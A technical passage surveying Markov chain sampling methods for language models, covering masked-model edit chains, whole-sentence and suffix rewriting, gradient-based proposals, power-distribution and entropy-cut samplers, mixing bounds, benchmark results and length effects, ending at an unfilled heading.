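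For translation, the chain accepted about 90% of proposals, but only 11% to 13% of steps changed the text. Most of the accepted proposals put the old token back, as the masked model does with "Paris". In free text, about one step in ten changed anything, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to rejection. More random proposals were rejected more often, and more predictable ones repeated the old token more often. When the chain could draw only from the likeliest tokens that together made up 80% of the probability, the share of steps that changed a translation fell from 11% to 5%. The translations still improved, from 24.7 to 27.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, even though the chain was exploring less.

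The free-text chains began as rows of blanks and accepted every proposal until no blanks were left. The translation chains began with the model's best guess for each blank. Because successive samples resemble each other, Goyal and colleagues ran many chains instead of taking several samples from one. This protects against near-duplicates, but if the starting texts all lead into the same mode, the samples will still misrepresent the target.

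In *Mix and Match*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) used the same kind of move to steer text. Their target combined BERT's score for fluency with a classifier for the desired property, such as positive sentiment. For revision tasks, they added penalties for departing from the source text. Each chain started from either the sentence to be revised or a prompt followed by blanks, and made 8 to 15 passes over the text without changing its length.

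The revisions were small. The sampler changed an average of 1.4 to 2.5 tokens per sentence when making story characters seem more active, and 1.8 to 2.8 when changing sentiment. Human writers changed 5.8 on the sentiment task. A trapped chain would make few changes, but this target penalised every changed token, so a chain that sampled from it correctly would also make few. Many sentiment edits also face no real barrier. In one example, the sampler turned a review describing poor service and acceptable food into praise for both. The chain could change one judgement at a time, because a review that praises the food and condemns the service is still good English.

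Making sentences formal was harder. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that the sampler often left emoticons and stray symbols in place, while systems that wrote the sentence from scratch removed them. They attribute this to the sampler's tendency to make minimal revisions. The fixed length must also have contributed, because the sampler could replace a symbol but not delete it.

Sana and colleagues studied chains of this kind again in 2026, with no reward and no rejection step. One of their BERT chains began at a sentence about a night train and was at a crime headline 10,000 steps later. In between, it stayed near particular texts for hundreds or thousands of steps at a time. They also started pairs of chains from unrelated web passages and let each pair share its random choices as far as possible. At low temperatures, the two chains did not reach the same text within 10,000 steps. At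 temperatures of about 1.5 to 2, they began to meet quickly, though longer texts needed higher temperatures. A failure to meet does not prove slow mixing, since a different way of sharing the random choices might bring the chains together sooner. But the long stays show that a chain can get stuck near fluent texts even without a reward.

Sana and colleagues also tested the capital-city example's assumption that a masked model's predictions fit a single distribution. They took four texts that differ in two positions, like the four sentences about capitals, and multiplied the model's probability ratios along the two routes between texts that differ in both positions. If the assumption holds, the two products are equal. In 300 such tests on each of five masked models, the logarithms of the products differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average, or a factor of about two. For GPT-2, which writes from left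 to right and so defines a probability for every text, the products agreed exactly. A factor of two is small next to a barrier of 10,000, but the mismatch means that a chain without a rejection step has no target fixed in advance against which to measure the barrier. The rejection step that Goyal and colleagues added provides that target but doesn't remove the barrier.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

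Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, abandoned single edits because the text between two good sentences can be improbable. To make "How are you?" Shakespearean, for example, a chain has to turn it into "How art thou?". The halfway sentence "How art you?" is ungrammatical, so the chain will probably reject it. BERT, trained on modern English, is also unlikely to suggest "art". They instead had Flan-T5-XXL, a model that follows instructions, rewrite the entire sentence at every step, which also lets the length change.

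They tested the sampler on LLaMA-7B, prompted to paraphrase a 13-token sentence. Exact samples are available for this target because the model generates text from left to right. There was no reward, so any barrier between paraphrases was a fluency barrier. They drew 100 samples with each method. After 10 whole-sentence proposals, the average log-probability of the samples was closer to that of 1,000 exact samples than it was after 130 single-token proposals. The comparison counts evaluations of LLaMA but not the computation needed to generate the proposals. It also provides little evidence about whether chains move between modes, because two quite different paraphrases can have the same log-probability, and a chain trapped in one of them could still match the exact samples on this measure.

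Forristal and colleagues changed the acceptance rule, which makes their result harder to interpret. Flan-T5 often copied the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain down. The correct rule includes the probability of writing the old sentence when given the new one. They replaced it with the probability of copying the old sentence when given the old one. Suppose the model copies the old sentence with probability 0.6, writes the new sentence from the old one with probability 0.01, and writes the old one from the new one with probability 0.0001. If the target gives both sentences the same probability, the correct rule accepts the rewrite with probability 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. The altered rule always accepts it, because 0.6/0.01 is greater than 1. The chain moves more, but the target is no longer guaranteed to be its stationary distribution, as Forristal and colleagues acknowledge.

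On practical tasks, the rewriting sampler did far better than Mix and Match, which edits one token at a time. An automatic classifier judged that the rewriting sampler made sentences formal in 91% of attempts, compared with 8% for Mix and Match. But drawing 100 rewrites from Flan-T5 without a chain and keeping the best-scoring one succeeded 88% of the time. On a combined measure of style, meaning and fluency, the chain won clearly in two of the four tasks (0.504 against 0.408 for formality), while this simpler method was marginally ahead in the other two. Much of the improvement over single-token edits therefore came from the better proposal model. Forristal and colleagues also kept only the best result of ten chains, which is a good way to find a high-scoring sentence but does not sample from the target.

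### Using gradients to choose the edits

A chain can also use the target to choose promising edits. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient measures how a text's log-probability changes when these numbers change slightly, so it gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible replacement at once.

Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, showed that three earlier samplers of this type do not converge to their targets. One of them moves through the continuous space of embeddings and then rounds to a nearby token. If "beer" has many synonyms close by and "water" has none, rounding can produce "beer" several times less often than "water" even when the target gives them equal probability.

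Du and colleagues avoided this by choosing directly among tokens. Let x stand for the embeddings of the current text and x′ for those of the proposal, and let U be the negative log of the target probability, up to a constant. The proposal is

q(x′ | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x) · (x′ − x) − (1/2s) ‖x′ − x‖)

where ∇U is the gradient and the double bars add up the absolute differences between the embeddings. The first term favours replacements that should raise the target probability. The second penalises distant ones, where the estimate is unreliable, and a small step size s makes this penalty stronger. The formula allows changes at every position, each drawn independently of the others. With the Metropolis–Hastings rule added, the chain converges to the right target, since every text of the given length has some chance of being the next proposal.

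The two theorems cover the proposal without the acceptance rule, on targets whose log-probability is a quadratic function of the embeddings. As the step size s goes to zero, the distribution that the chain settles into approaches the target, but the mixing time grows at least as fast as a constant times exp(c/2s), where c depends on the distances between embeddings. So without a rejection step, a small s makes the chain accurate but slow. In the proof, the chain slows down because almost every proposal at a tiny step size is the current text, not because of barriers. Neither theorem bounds the mixing time of the chain with the acceptance rule on a real language model.

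In experiments with GPT-2, the corrected chains started from 20 random tokens and came close to the average log-probability of exact samples within 100 steps. At first, they changed several tokens at once. Once sentences began to form, the proposals changed at most one token, and about 15% changed none. Du and colleagues therefore switched to a sampler that edits one position at a time and never proposes the current token. Gradients help a chain get from random tokens to a sentence faster, but to move from one good sentence to another, it must still cross fluency barriers with single-token edits.

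Their sampler also worked with a strong tilt. For restaurant reviews about a given cuisine, the reward was a classifier's log-probability for that cuisine, with λ = 25. After 4,000 steps per chain, a separate classifier identified the right cuisine in 99% of the samples. If a chain had to move between two reviews, each with a classifier probability of 0.99, through one with a probability of 0.5, the reward alone would make the intermediate review about 26 million times less probable than either of the others. The 99% success rate shows that the chains find good reviews, but they can do that without ever crossing from one kind to another.

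### Do larger rewrites lower acceptance?

Rewriting many tokens at once gives the chain more chances to spoil the text, so the extra rejected proposals may outweigh the benefit of larger jumps. Goyal and colleagues expected this problem. In a second version of their sampler, they blanked out a block of positions and filled each one independently, but they shrank the blocks during the run until the chain was editing single tokens again.

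Their figures at first seem to refute the objection. Moving from single tokens to blocks raised the share of steps that changed the text from about 12% to 41% in translation and from about 9% to 20% in free text. Some increase is inevitable, because a block of several tokens is more likely to include at least one new token. To allow for this, the chain can be compared with a version that accepts everything, which changed the translation in 36% of steps with single tokens and 77% with blocks. The chain with a rejection step made a third as many changes as that version with single tokens (0.12/0.36) and just over half as many with blocks (0.41/0.77), so acceptance went up on this rough measure.

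But these are averages over whole runs, and the largest blocks came at the start, when the text was poor and almost any change improved it. They don't measure how often a chain would accept a large block once it had a good translation, which is when it needs to cross a barrier. The smaller gain in free text, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to high rejection rates, fits the objection better. The gradient-based sampler also fits it better, because its proposals shrank to a single token as the text improved.

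The chance that the chain accepts a large rewrite depends on how well the proposal matches the target. The chain always accepts a block drawn from the target's exact distribution given the rest of the text, whatever the block's size. But if each new token divides the acceptance ratio by 1.5, a 20-token rewrite has only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being accepted. Goyal and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a preliminary test that used BERT's proposals and took GPT-2's probabilities as the target. The chain rejected most proposals and explored little.

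Suffix resampling from the base model has no such penalty per token. At λ = 20, if a rewrite lowers the reward by 0.1 and leaves the length unchanged, the chain accepts it with probability exp(−2), or about 14%, whether it replaces two tokens or 200. But replacing 200 tokens of a good answer usually risks a larger drop in reward, and the chain is less likely to accept a drop of any given size when λ is larger.

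## Why do small changes to a text rarely change its approach?

Suffix resampling avoids broken text, but each new ending continues the old beginning, and the beginning often determines the approach. If a proof opens with "Suppose, for contradiction, that", a chain can resample from points after those words thousands of times and still produce a proof by contradiction.

### The cost of an early decision

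Suppose two families of 500-token answers first differ at token 5. A uniformly chosen cut has a 1 in 100 chance of falling on one of the first five positions, which it must do to rewrite token 5. If the model then writes an answer from the other family 1 time in 1,000, the chain proposes a direct crossing once in 100,000 steps on average, and may still reject it. Each step rewrites about 250 tokens, so the chain generates about 25 million tokens per proposed crossing. Writing answers from scratch would produce one from the other family after about 1,000 attempts, or 500,000 tokens.

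The factor of 100 comes from the position of the cut and can't exceed the number of tokens in the text, while the factor of 1,000 comes from the rarity of the other family and has no such limit. On a long text, locality can slow suffix resampling by a factor of hundreds or thousands, but a barrier or a very rare family can slow it by an astronomical factor.

Chains that change one word at a time also face barriers between fluent texts. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) gives the example of the name "Papua New Guinea". To free the chain, that paper resets the whole text to blanks with probability 0.001 on each pass. This works, but the share of time the chain then spends on each phrase depends partly on where the restarts lead. *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (2020) instead uses a tree search to propose changes to more than one word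 at a time.

### Karan and Du's power sampler

The best-known sampler with uniform cuts is the one that Karan and Du built for the power distribution. It does not start from a complete text. It grows the text in blocks of B = 192 tokens, up to a maximum of 3,072, and revises what it has after each block:

1. Extend the current text by one block, using the base model at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a cut position uniformly from the whole text so far.
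3. Keep the tokens before the cut and rewrite the rest, up to the end of the current block, again at temperature 1/α.
4. Accept or reject the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with the power distribution over texts of the current length as the target.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, go back to step 1.

For reasoning tasks, Karan and Du set α = 4. Write g(ending) for the probability that the low-temperature model writes a given ending after the kept tokens. As long as no text ends early, all texts in a stage have the same length, and the acceptance probability is

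A = min{1, [p(y′)/p(y)]^α × g(old ending)/g(new ending)}

It has a simpler form. At temperature 1/α, the model writes each token with probability p^α/s, where s is the sum of p^α over all possible next tokens. The factors of p^α cancel, leaving

A = min{1, (product of s along the new ending) / (product of s along the old ending)}

With α = 4, s is 1 where the model is certain of the next token and 1/8 where its probability is split evenly between two tokens. If a rewrite has one more of these even splits than the old ending and otherwise matches it, the chain accepts it with probability 1/8. The chain therefore favours endings with few positions where the model is uncertain of the next token.

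Low-temperature rewriting can make an early decision harder to reverse. Suppose the model chooses approach A with probability 0.9 and approach B with 0.1, and that A leads to 19 equally likely proofs while B leads to only one. With α = 4, the power distribution gives B about 51% of the probability, because its single proof is more likely than any of the 19. When a chain in A cuts the text at the fork and rewrites at ordinary temperature, it proposes B once in 10 attempts and always accepts it. At temperature 1/4 it also always accepts B, but proposes it only once in 6,562 attempts. If the cut reaches the fork once in 100 steps, moving from A to B takes about 656,000 steps at temperature 1/4, compared with 1,000 at ordinary temperature. But a long ending rewritten at ordinary temperature contains many unlikely tokens, so the chain usually rejects it. Karan and Du found that temperature 1/α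 worked best for reasoning, but a higher temperature of 0.5 was better for general requests.

They warn of exponentially slow mixing and grow the text in blocks to counter it, since each stage gives the next a reasonable start. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) repeats the warning and uses the same remedy. Growing the text also makes the chain revise early tokens more often, because the text is short at first. In a text of three blocks with 30 revisions in total, the chain rewrites a decision at token 5 an average of 0.48 times, compared with 0.26 if it made all 30 on the full text. In 62% of runs, it still never rewrites that decision.

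An earlier stage can also favour the wrong family. In Karan and Du's example with the texts ab, ba and bb, a should come first 56% of the time. If the blocks were one token long, the first stage would put a first only 39% of the time, as low-temperature sampling does. The second stage would have to go back to the first token to correct the proportions. In longer texts, each added block makes a return to the first token less likely.

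The revisions take a lot of computation. Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of revisions per block, T the length of the text and B the length of a block. With N = 10 and their average text length of 679 tokens, this gives 8.84. The formula approximates a sum over stages and is accurate only when there are many blocks. Adding up the four stages of a 679-token text gives about 13.5. *Power-SMC* (2026), which proposes a parallel alternative, measured the sampler's running time at 16 to 28 times that of ordinary sampling on four models.

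### What the power sampler achieved

Karan and Du tested three small models on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with the power sampler. The same model scored 78.5% after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On HumanEval, all three models did better with the power sampler than after reinforcement learning. The gap was largest for Phi-3.5-mini, which solved 73.2% of the tasks with the power sampler and 13.4% after reinforcement learning.

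It also beat low-temperature sampling in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by between 1.5 and 14.7 percentage points. This comparison is more relevant to the Markov chain because low-temperature sampling uses the same proposals without revising them. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained.

Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 3 to 4 points with the first two revisions per block, by up to another 3 to 4 points between two and ten revisions, and hardly at all after that. Accuracy would level off in this way whether the chain had reached its target distribution or had settled into a single approach and finished refining it.

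Separate runs of the power sampler remain varied. Karan and Du counted a problem as solved if any of k runs solved it. By this measure, the sampler beat the trained model on MATH500 for every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. But each run writes its own first block, so runs can take different approaches even if no chain ever changes its approach.

### Cutting where the model is uncertain

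Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu keep this sampler and change only how it chooses the cut. They argue that a solution contains a few consequential decisions followed by long stretches that work them out, and that most uniform cuts land in those stretches. To find the decisions automatically, they use the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

h_t = −Σ p(v | tokens before t) log p(v | tokens before t), summed over all tokens v

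Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and high when many tokens are plausible. It often stays high for several tokens after a decision, so Zhou and colleagues use its increase from one position to the next, Δ_t = max{0, h_t − h_(t−1)}. Their sampler, Entropy-Cut Metropolis–Hastings, cuts at position m with probability

c(m | y) = Δ_m^γ / Σ_t Δ_t^γ

When γ = 0, every position is equally likely to be cut. The experiments use γ = 4, which makes a position with a jump of 2 about 256 times as likely to be cut as one with a jump of 0.5. The rule needs no extra model evaluations, because the model already computes these probabilities when it scores the text.

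The chance of cutting at m now depends on the text, so the acceptance probability needs a correction:

A = min{1, [p(y′)/p(y)]^α × g(old ending)/g(new ending) × c(m | y′)/c(m | y)}

Δ_m depends only on tokens before the cut, which the two texts share, so the correction equals the sum of Δ_t^γ over the old text divided by the same sum over the new one. If a rewrite triples the sum, the correction divides the acceptance ratio by three. This makes the chain less likely to accept endings with more or larger jumps in uncertainty.

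The chain can cut the text only where entropy rises, so tokens before the first rise can never change. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding a small constant to every position's weight restores the convergence guarantee, but their pseudocode omits the constant.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed a similar rule in *Sample Where You Struggle*. Their sampler skips the revisions for any block whose entropy stays below a threshold, and elsewhere is more likely to cut just before a high-entropy token. It also draws five candidate endings per step instead of one. They leave out the correction for the choice of cut, so the power distribution is only approximately stationary. When they measured the missing factor in a version with one candidate per step, its logarithm averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. But 1.4% of accepted moves had no possible return move,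 so an exact sampler would have rejected them.

### The reasoning-tree theorem

To show that their cuts speed up mixing, Zhou and colleagues represent all possible solutions as a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete text of T tokens. The path branches wherever the model has a real decision to make, and between branches the next token is fixed. They impose four conditions:

- The target probability of every path is within a factor of e^η of the uniform probability, where η measures the departure from perfect symmetry.
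- From any point on any path, the proposal model writes the rest of the path with at least e^(−η) times its uniform probability.
- Entropy jumps by the same amount at every branch and nowhere else.
- The subtrees below any branch have the same shape, so every path has the same number of decisions, k.

Under these conditions, if the text is written in one stage instead of growing in blocks, the entropy-cut chain comes within total variation distance ε of its target after at most about e^(2η) k log(1/ε) steps. The chain with uniform cuts needs at least on the order of T/b steps if the first decision is at depth b, no more than halfway through the text.

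The proof of the upper bound is similar to the earlier one for whole-text proposals. All k jumps are equal, so the entropy rule cuts at the first decision with probability 1/k, and the model then redraws every decision. The target probability of any path is at most e^(2η) times its probability under this proposal, so a redraw behaves like a fresh sample from the target with probability at least e^(−2η). The chain therefore gets a fresh sample at least once every e^(2η) k steps on average. The lower bound holds because the chain with uniform cuts can change its first decision only when a cut falls at or before depth b, which happens with probability b/T at each step.

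Suppose a text has 500 tokens and ten decisions, the first at token 5, and η = 0. Entropy cuts then bring the distance below 1/4 within 14 steps, while uniform cuts need at least 29. The argument for the upper bound also works for uniform cuts, with b/T in place of 1/k, and shows that 138 steps are enough. The advantage of entropy cuts depends on decisions being scarce. If the text had 200 equally uncertain decisions, entropy cuts would reach the first one once in 200 steps on average, half as often as uniform cuts.

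### How far the theorem reaches

The bound becomes useless when the target is far from uniform, as it usually is under a strong tilt. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no decisions, and the base model gives one answer a 60% probability each time. With α = 4, the power distribution raises that to about 84%. The least likely path is then about e^11 times less likely than under a uniform distribution, so η is about 11, and the theorem guarantees mixing only within about 60 billion steps. In fact, 14 steps are still enough, because the decisions are independent and low-temperature proposals therefore match the target exactly.

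The proof depends on the largest ratio of target to proposal probability when the chain redraws the text from the first decision, and e^(2η) is only an upper bound on that ratio. It is the same kind of ratio as w*, which sets the relaxation time for whole-text proposals, and the choice of cut does not change it. In the example with two families that part at token 5, suppose the text has ten equally uncertain decisions. Entropy cuts then reach the fork once in 10 steps instead of once in 100, so a direct crossing takes about 10,000 steps instead of 100,000. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the rarity of the other family.

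The same proof gives a smaller bound, e^(2η) log(1/ε), for a chain that rewrites the whole text at every step. This bound lacks the factor k, and at η = 0 a single step produces an exact sample. Under the theorem's conditions, then, keeping part of the old text only slows the chain down. Partial rewrites are useful when good texts are rare and the chain has to improve one in stages, but the theorem assumes a near-uniform target, which rules out that case.

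An experiment in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* is consistent with this. Its target was the language model's own distribution restricted to texts that obey a grammar, with no further reward. After ten steps, uniform cuts had reduced the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target by a factor of 2.11, cuts weighted towards uncertain positions by 2.42, and complete rewrites by 5.07. The ranking is more reliable than the factors because the estimate includes an unknown constant. A complete rewrite also generates about twice as many tokens per step as a rewrite from a uniform cut. With a sharply tilted target, complete rewrites would lose their advantage in reducing divergence because the chain would reject nearly all of them.

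### Do entropy jumps mark decisions?

The theorem assumes that entropy jumps occur exactly at decisions. Zhou and colleagues tested this link by writing one solution to each MATH500 problem and choosing ten cuts, five from the tenth of positions with the largest jumps and five from the tenth with the smallest. They rewrote the ending 16 times from each cut. The average edit distance between two endings, as a share of their length, was 0.287 for large jumps and 0.216 for small ones. The number of different final answers, divided by the number of rewrites, was 0.63 for large jumps and 0.47 for small ones.

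Large jumps thus lead to more varied endings, but the difference is modest. Even from the smallest jumps, 16 rewrites produced between seven and eight different answers on average. A rewrite also redraws every later decision, so its ending can differ even if the cut is in the middle of a routine calculation. A different answer doesn't always mean a different approach, since a single arithmetic error can change the answer.

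In a second test, Zhou and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether the solution could have taken a substantially different course at each cut. They did not tell it which sampler had made the cut. On MATH500, it classified 19.6% of entropy cuts and 5.6% of uniform cuts as decision points. On HumanEval, the figures were 29.0% and 9.3%. Entropy cuts therefore fall on decision points about three times as often as uniform cuts, although most still do not. Decision points include choices of the next equation as well as choices of a proof method, so the share of cuts that let the chain change its overall approach must be lower than these figures.

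### Does the higher accuracy come from faster mixing?

Zhou and colleagues compared the samplers on five small models and added AIME26, a set of 30 olympiad-style problems from 2026. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers from low-temperature sampling, uniform cuts and entropy cuts, in that order.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AIME26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.3 / 67.4 / 71.9 | 64.3 / 66.8 / 68.9 | 29.5 / 29.4 / 30.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 / 9.4 |
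| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.3 / 73.1 / 79.0 | 55.8 / 59.8 / 59.9 | 33.1 / 32.4 / 34.1 | 6.4 / 9.5 / 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 77.3 / 79.5 / 80.2 | 73.7 / 75.8 / 79.3 | 37.6 / 38.8 / 40.0 | 6.4 / 9.5 / 10.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.3 / 49.1 / 49.7 | 62.2 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 32.5 / 31.8 / 32.8 | 1.6 / 2.9 / 3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 66.4 / 68.7 / 68.8 | 65.5 / 67.9 / 68.4 | 32.1 / 32.0 / 33.3 | 6.8 / 8.0 / 8.7 |

Entropy cuts score higher than uniform cuts in all 20 cells, but often by less than one point. Zhou and colleagues tested the difference in six of these settings and found it statistically significant in two of them, MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and HumanEval with Qwen3-8B-Base. In the paired runs for HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, uniform cuts scored slightly higher, 60.3% to 58.7%.

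They also gave best-of-n sampling the same token budget as the entropy-cut chain, counting rejected proposals. Best-of-n generated independent solutions until the budget ran out and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. When those solutions came from ordinary sampling, the entropy-cut chain scored higher in all six settings, for example by 78.8% to 75.7% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they came from low-temperature sampling, it scored higher in five of the six, and lower on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 58.9% to 61.0%. The chain therefore uses its tokens well, but part of its lead may come from how best-of-n chose its answer. On AIME26 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, picking the likeliest of many low-temperature solutions scored 4.1%, while a single low-temperature solution scored 6.2%.

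These scores don't measure mixing, because a chain can become more accurate by finding one good approach and staying with it. Talwar and colleagues attribute the gains of Karan and Du's sampler to this kind of search. Sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many texts side by side and duplicates the promising ones, has no chain that could move between approaches. Yet in the same comparison, on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 78.9%, almost the same as entropy cuts at 79.0%.

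With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the entropy-cut chain produces answers with higher log-probabilities than the uniform-cut chain, though both have the same target distribution. If both had reached it, their log-probabilities would follow the same distribution, so at least one chain is still far from the target when it stops. It is probably the uniform-cut chain, because a power distribution favours likely texts. But the distribution of log-probabilities under the target is unknown, so we can't tell from this comparison how close the entropy-cut chain is to it.

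Experiments by Guo and colleagues offer a more direct check on whether accuracy depends on revisiting early decisions. They compared a version of their sampler that can cut anywhere in the text with one that can cut only in the current block. The second version cannot reconsider an approach chosen in an earlier block. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the unrestricted version scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond and the restricted version 38.4%, a difference of eight questions in a single run. On HumanEval, the restricted version was ahead by 62.2% to 60.4%. On MATH500, where Zhou and colleagues found their largest gain, the scores were 75.8% and 75.4%, so being able to return to earlier blocks made almost no difference to accuracy there.

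## Do differences in length trap a chain?

Good answers to the same prompt can differ greatly in length, and a sampler may return only the short ones or only the long ones. This may happen because the chain moves slowly between lengths, or because its moves cannot change the length at all. The target itself may also favour one length, or a shortcut in the program may let texts shrink but not grow.

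### Insertions and deletions

If a chain that only replaces tokens starts from a 20-token text, it samples from the target restricted to 20-token texts, however long it runs. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds insertions and deletions to Gibbs sampling. At each step, the sampler picks a random position in the sentence and replaces, inserts or deletes a word there, with probability 1/3 each. It can turn any sentence into any other, if necessary by deleting every word and inserting new ones.

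The acceptance rule has to compare each insertion with the deletion that would undo it. A text of any length has a probability rather than a density, so the ordinary Metropolis–Hastings rule applies and only the proposal probabilities need care. Continuous quantities are harder to compare, because a probability density over ten numbers has different units from one over eleven. Peter Green's reversible-jump method, published in 1995, solves this by adding random numbers to the smaller set until the two sets have the same size, and correcting for any stretching when it maps one set onto the other.

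Let x be the current sentence, x′ the same sentence with one more word, and g(x′ | x) the probability of drawing that word for the chosen place. The rule is

A(insertion) = min{1, π(x′) / [π(x) g(x′ | x)]}

and a deletion from x′ to x uses the inverse of the same ratio. The rule contains no factor for the choice of place. This is correct if the chain chooses evenly among all the gaps in the sentence, including both ends. A sentence of n words has n + 1 gaps, and the longer sentence has n + 1 words that could be deleted, so the two chances cancel.

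Miao and colleagues draw the new word in proportion to the target probability of the resulting sentence. (To save time, they first discard words that seem unlikely given the words before or after the gap.) The drawn word then cancels from the ratio, leaving

A(insertion) = min{1, total probability of all sentences with one more word at that place / π(x)}

If those longer sentences together have a tenth of the probability of the current one, the chain accepts an insertion there one time in ten, whichever word it draws. It always accepts the deletion that undoes the insertion.

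When paraphrasing questions, the sampler accepted every replacement, but only 8% to 11% of insertions and 3% to 5% of deletions. Each kind of move made up a third of the proposals, so the length changed in only 4% to 5% of steps. The sampler accepted about two to four times as many insertions as deletions, so its sentences grew by roughly one word every 40 to 80 steps. The chain was therefore not in equilibrium, where it would add as many words as it removed.

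Chains of this kind can lengthen a text when the target gives longer versions higher probability. Starting from a bare list of keywords, the sampler took about 150 steps to produce a fluent sentence. But when a chain moves between two good sentences, insertions meet the same fluency barriers as replacements. In one run, the sampler changed "which movie do you like best" to "which movie do you think the best" and then to "which movie do you think is the best". The middle sentence is only slightly odd, so the chain could pass through it. A chain adding a second argument to a proof one word at a time would have to pass through dozens of broken versions.

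### The length factor in suffix resampling

Suffix resampling doesn't have this difficulty, because the base model determines the length of the new ending. Length appears in Faria and Smith's acceptance rule only in the factor old length / new length, which corrects for choosing a position uniformly.

The length factor in the acceptance ratio is mild. It halves the ratio for a move from 200 to 400 tokens and doubles it for the return move. At λ = 20, a reward difference of 0.035 has the same effect. The factor does not grow with λ or build up over several moves. Going from 200 to 400 tokens by way of 300 gives 2/3 × 3/4, which is also one half. The factor corrects a bias towards longer texts, so it does not make the samples too short. Without it, the chain would sample each text in proportion to its target probability times its length, and a 400-token text would come up twice as often as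 it should relative to a 200-token one.

### When the target prefers a length

Suppose that the base model is equally likely to write any length from 10 to 30 tokens, and that each token has two equally likely values. There are 2^L texts of length L, each with a probability proportional to 2^(−L). The power distribution raises these probabilities to the power α, so all texts of length L together have a weight of

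2^L × 2^(−αL) = 2^(−(α−1)L)

At α = 4, the 10-token texts outweigh the 20-token texts by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. Their weights can be compared directly because, as *Power-SMC* notes, a single normalisation covers texts of every length. A chain that stays near ten tokens is therefore sampling this target correctly, and getting longer answers would require a different target.

The power distribution favors predictable texts, which are not always short. A token with probability 1 does not lower a text's weight at any α, so a long but predictable text can have more weight than a short and surprising one. The model's tendency to stop also matters, because the power distribution raises the probability of stopping to the power α too. If the base model wrote 999 texts of 20 tokens for every text of 10, the 20-token texts would be about 900 times as likely as the 10-token texts at α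 = 4.

Real outputs show no sign of a length preference as steep as the toy model's. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that, with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, answers were of similar length under every decoding method except beam search. Beam search, which repeatedly extends the likeliest partial texts, produced very long answers. Picking the likeliest of several independent samples typically gave shorter but less probable answers than two approximate samplers for the power distribution. The samplers may not have reached the power distribution, so neither comparison shows which lengths it favours.

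A reward can add its own preference for longer or shorter text. Reward models often score long answers highly whether or not they are helpful, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found both preferences when they tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with correct answers of about 170 words and then with the same answers padded to about 480. Length made a significant difference for all five. An older model favoured the padded answers, while several newer ones penalised them, so a concise wrong answer could score higher than a wordy correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this overcorrection to training data chosen to remove the old preference for length.

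A strong tilt magnifies even a small preference for length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) models the length part of the reward as a fixed amount ρ per token. If ρ is 0.001 and λ is 20, an extra 200 tokens multiply a text's weight by about 55.

### A short mode and a long mode

A constant reward per token cannot produce two separate modes in the toy model. If the weight of a text is p(y)^α exp(λ r(y)), with r(y) = ρL, the logarithm of the total weight at length L is, up to a constant,

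−(α − 1) L log 2 + λρL

This is a straight line, so unless it is flat, the target is highest at one end of the range. The target can have two modes only if the reward rises steeply somewhere in the middle.

Suppose that texts of 20 or more tokens earn a reward of 1, perhaps because they have room for an example, and shorter ones earn 0. With α = 4 and λ = 30 log 2, about 20.8, the 10-token and 20-token texts have equal total weight. The total weight is about 33,000 times smaller at 15 tokens and 134 million times smaller at 19 tokens, where the texts are nine tokens longer than the 10-token ones but still earn no reward.

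A chain of insertions and deletions has to cross this gap one token at a time. From 10 tokens, each insertion divides the total weight by eight, so the chain accepts only one insertion in eight and usually deletes the new token soon after. If a third of its proposals are insertions and a third are deletions, it takes about a billion steps on average to reach 20 tokens. Suffix resampling from the base model can cross the gap in one step. One rewrite in 21 has 20 tokens, and the length factor roughly halves the chance of acceptance, so the chain crosses about once in 40 steps.

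It is unclear whether real reward models create such gaps. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites measurements in which a reward model's score stopped rising with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. In the toy model, a reward that rises and then levels off gives only one preferred length. But *CoLD* (2025) studies reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution and traces their bias partly to wordy phrasing, which need not increase smoothly with the number of tokens. A reward for including a particular element, such as a check of the final answer, could also create a jump in reward. None of this work measures whether a chain gets stuck at one length.

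### Texts that can shrink but not grow back

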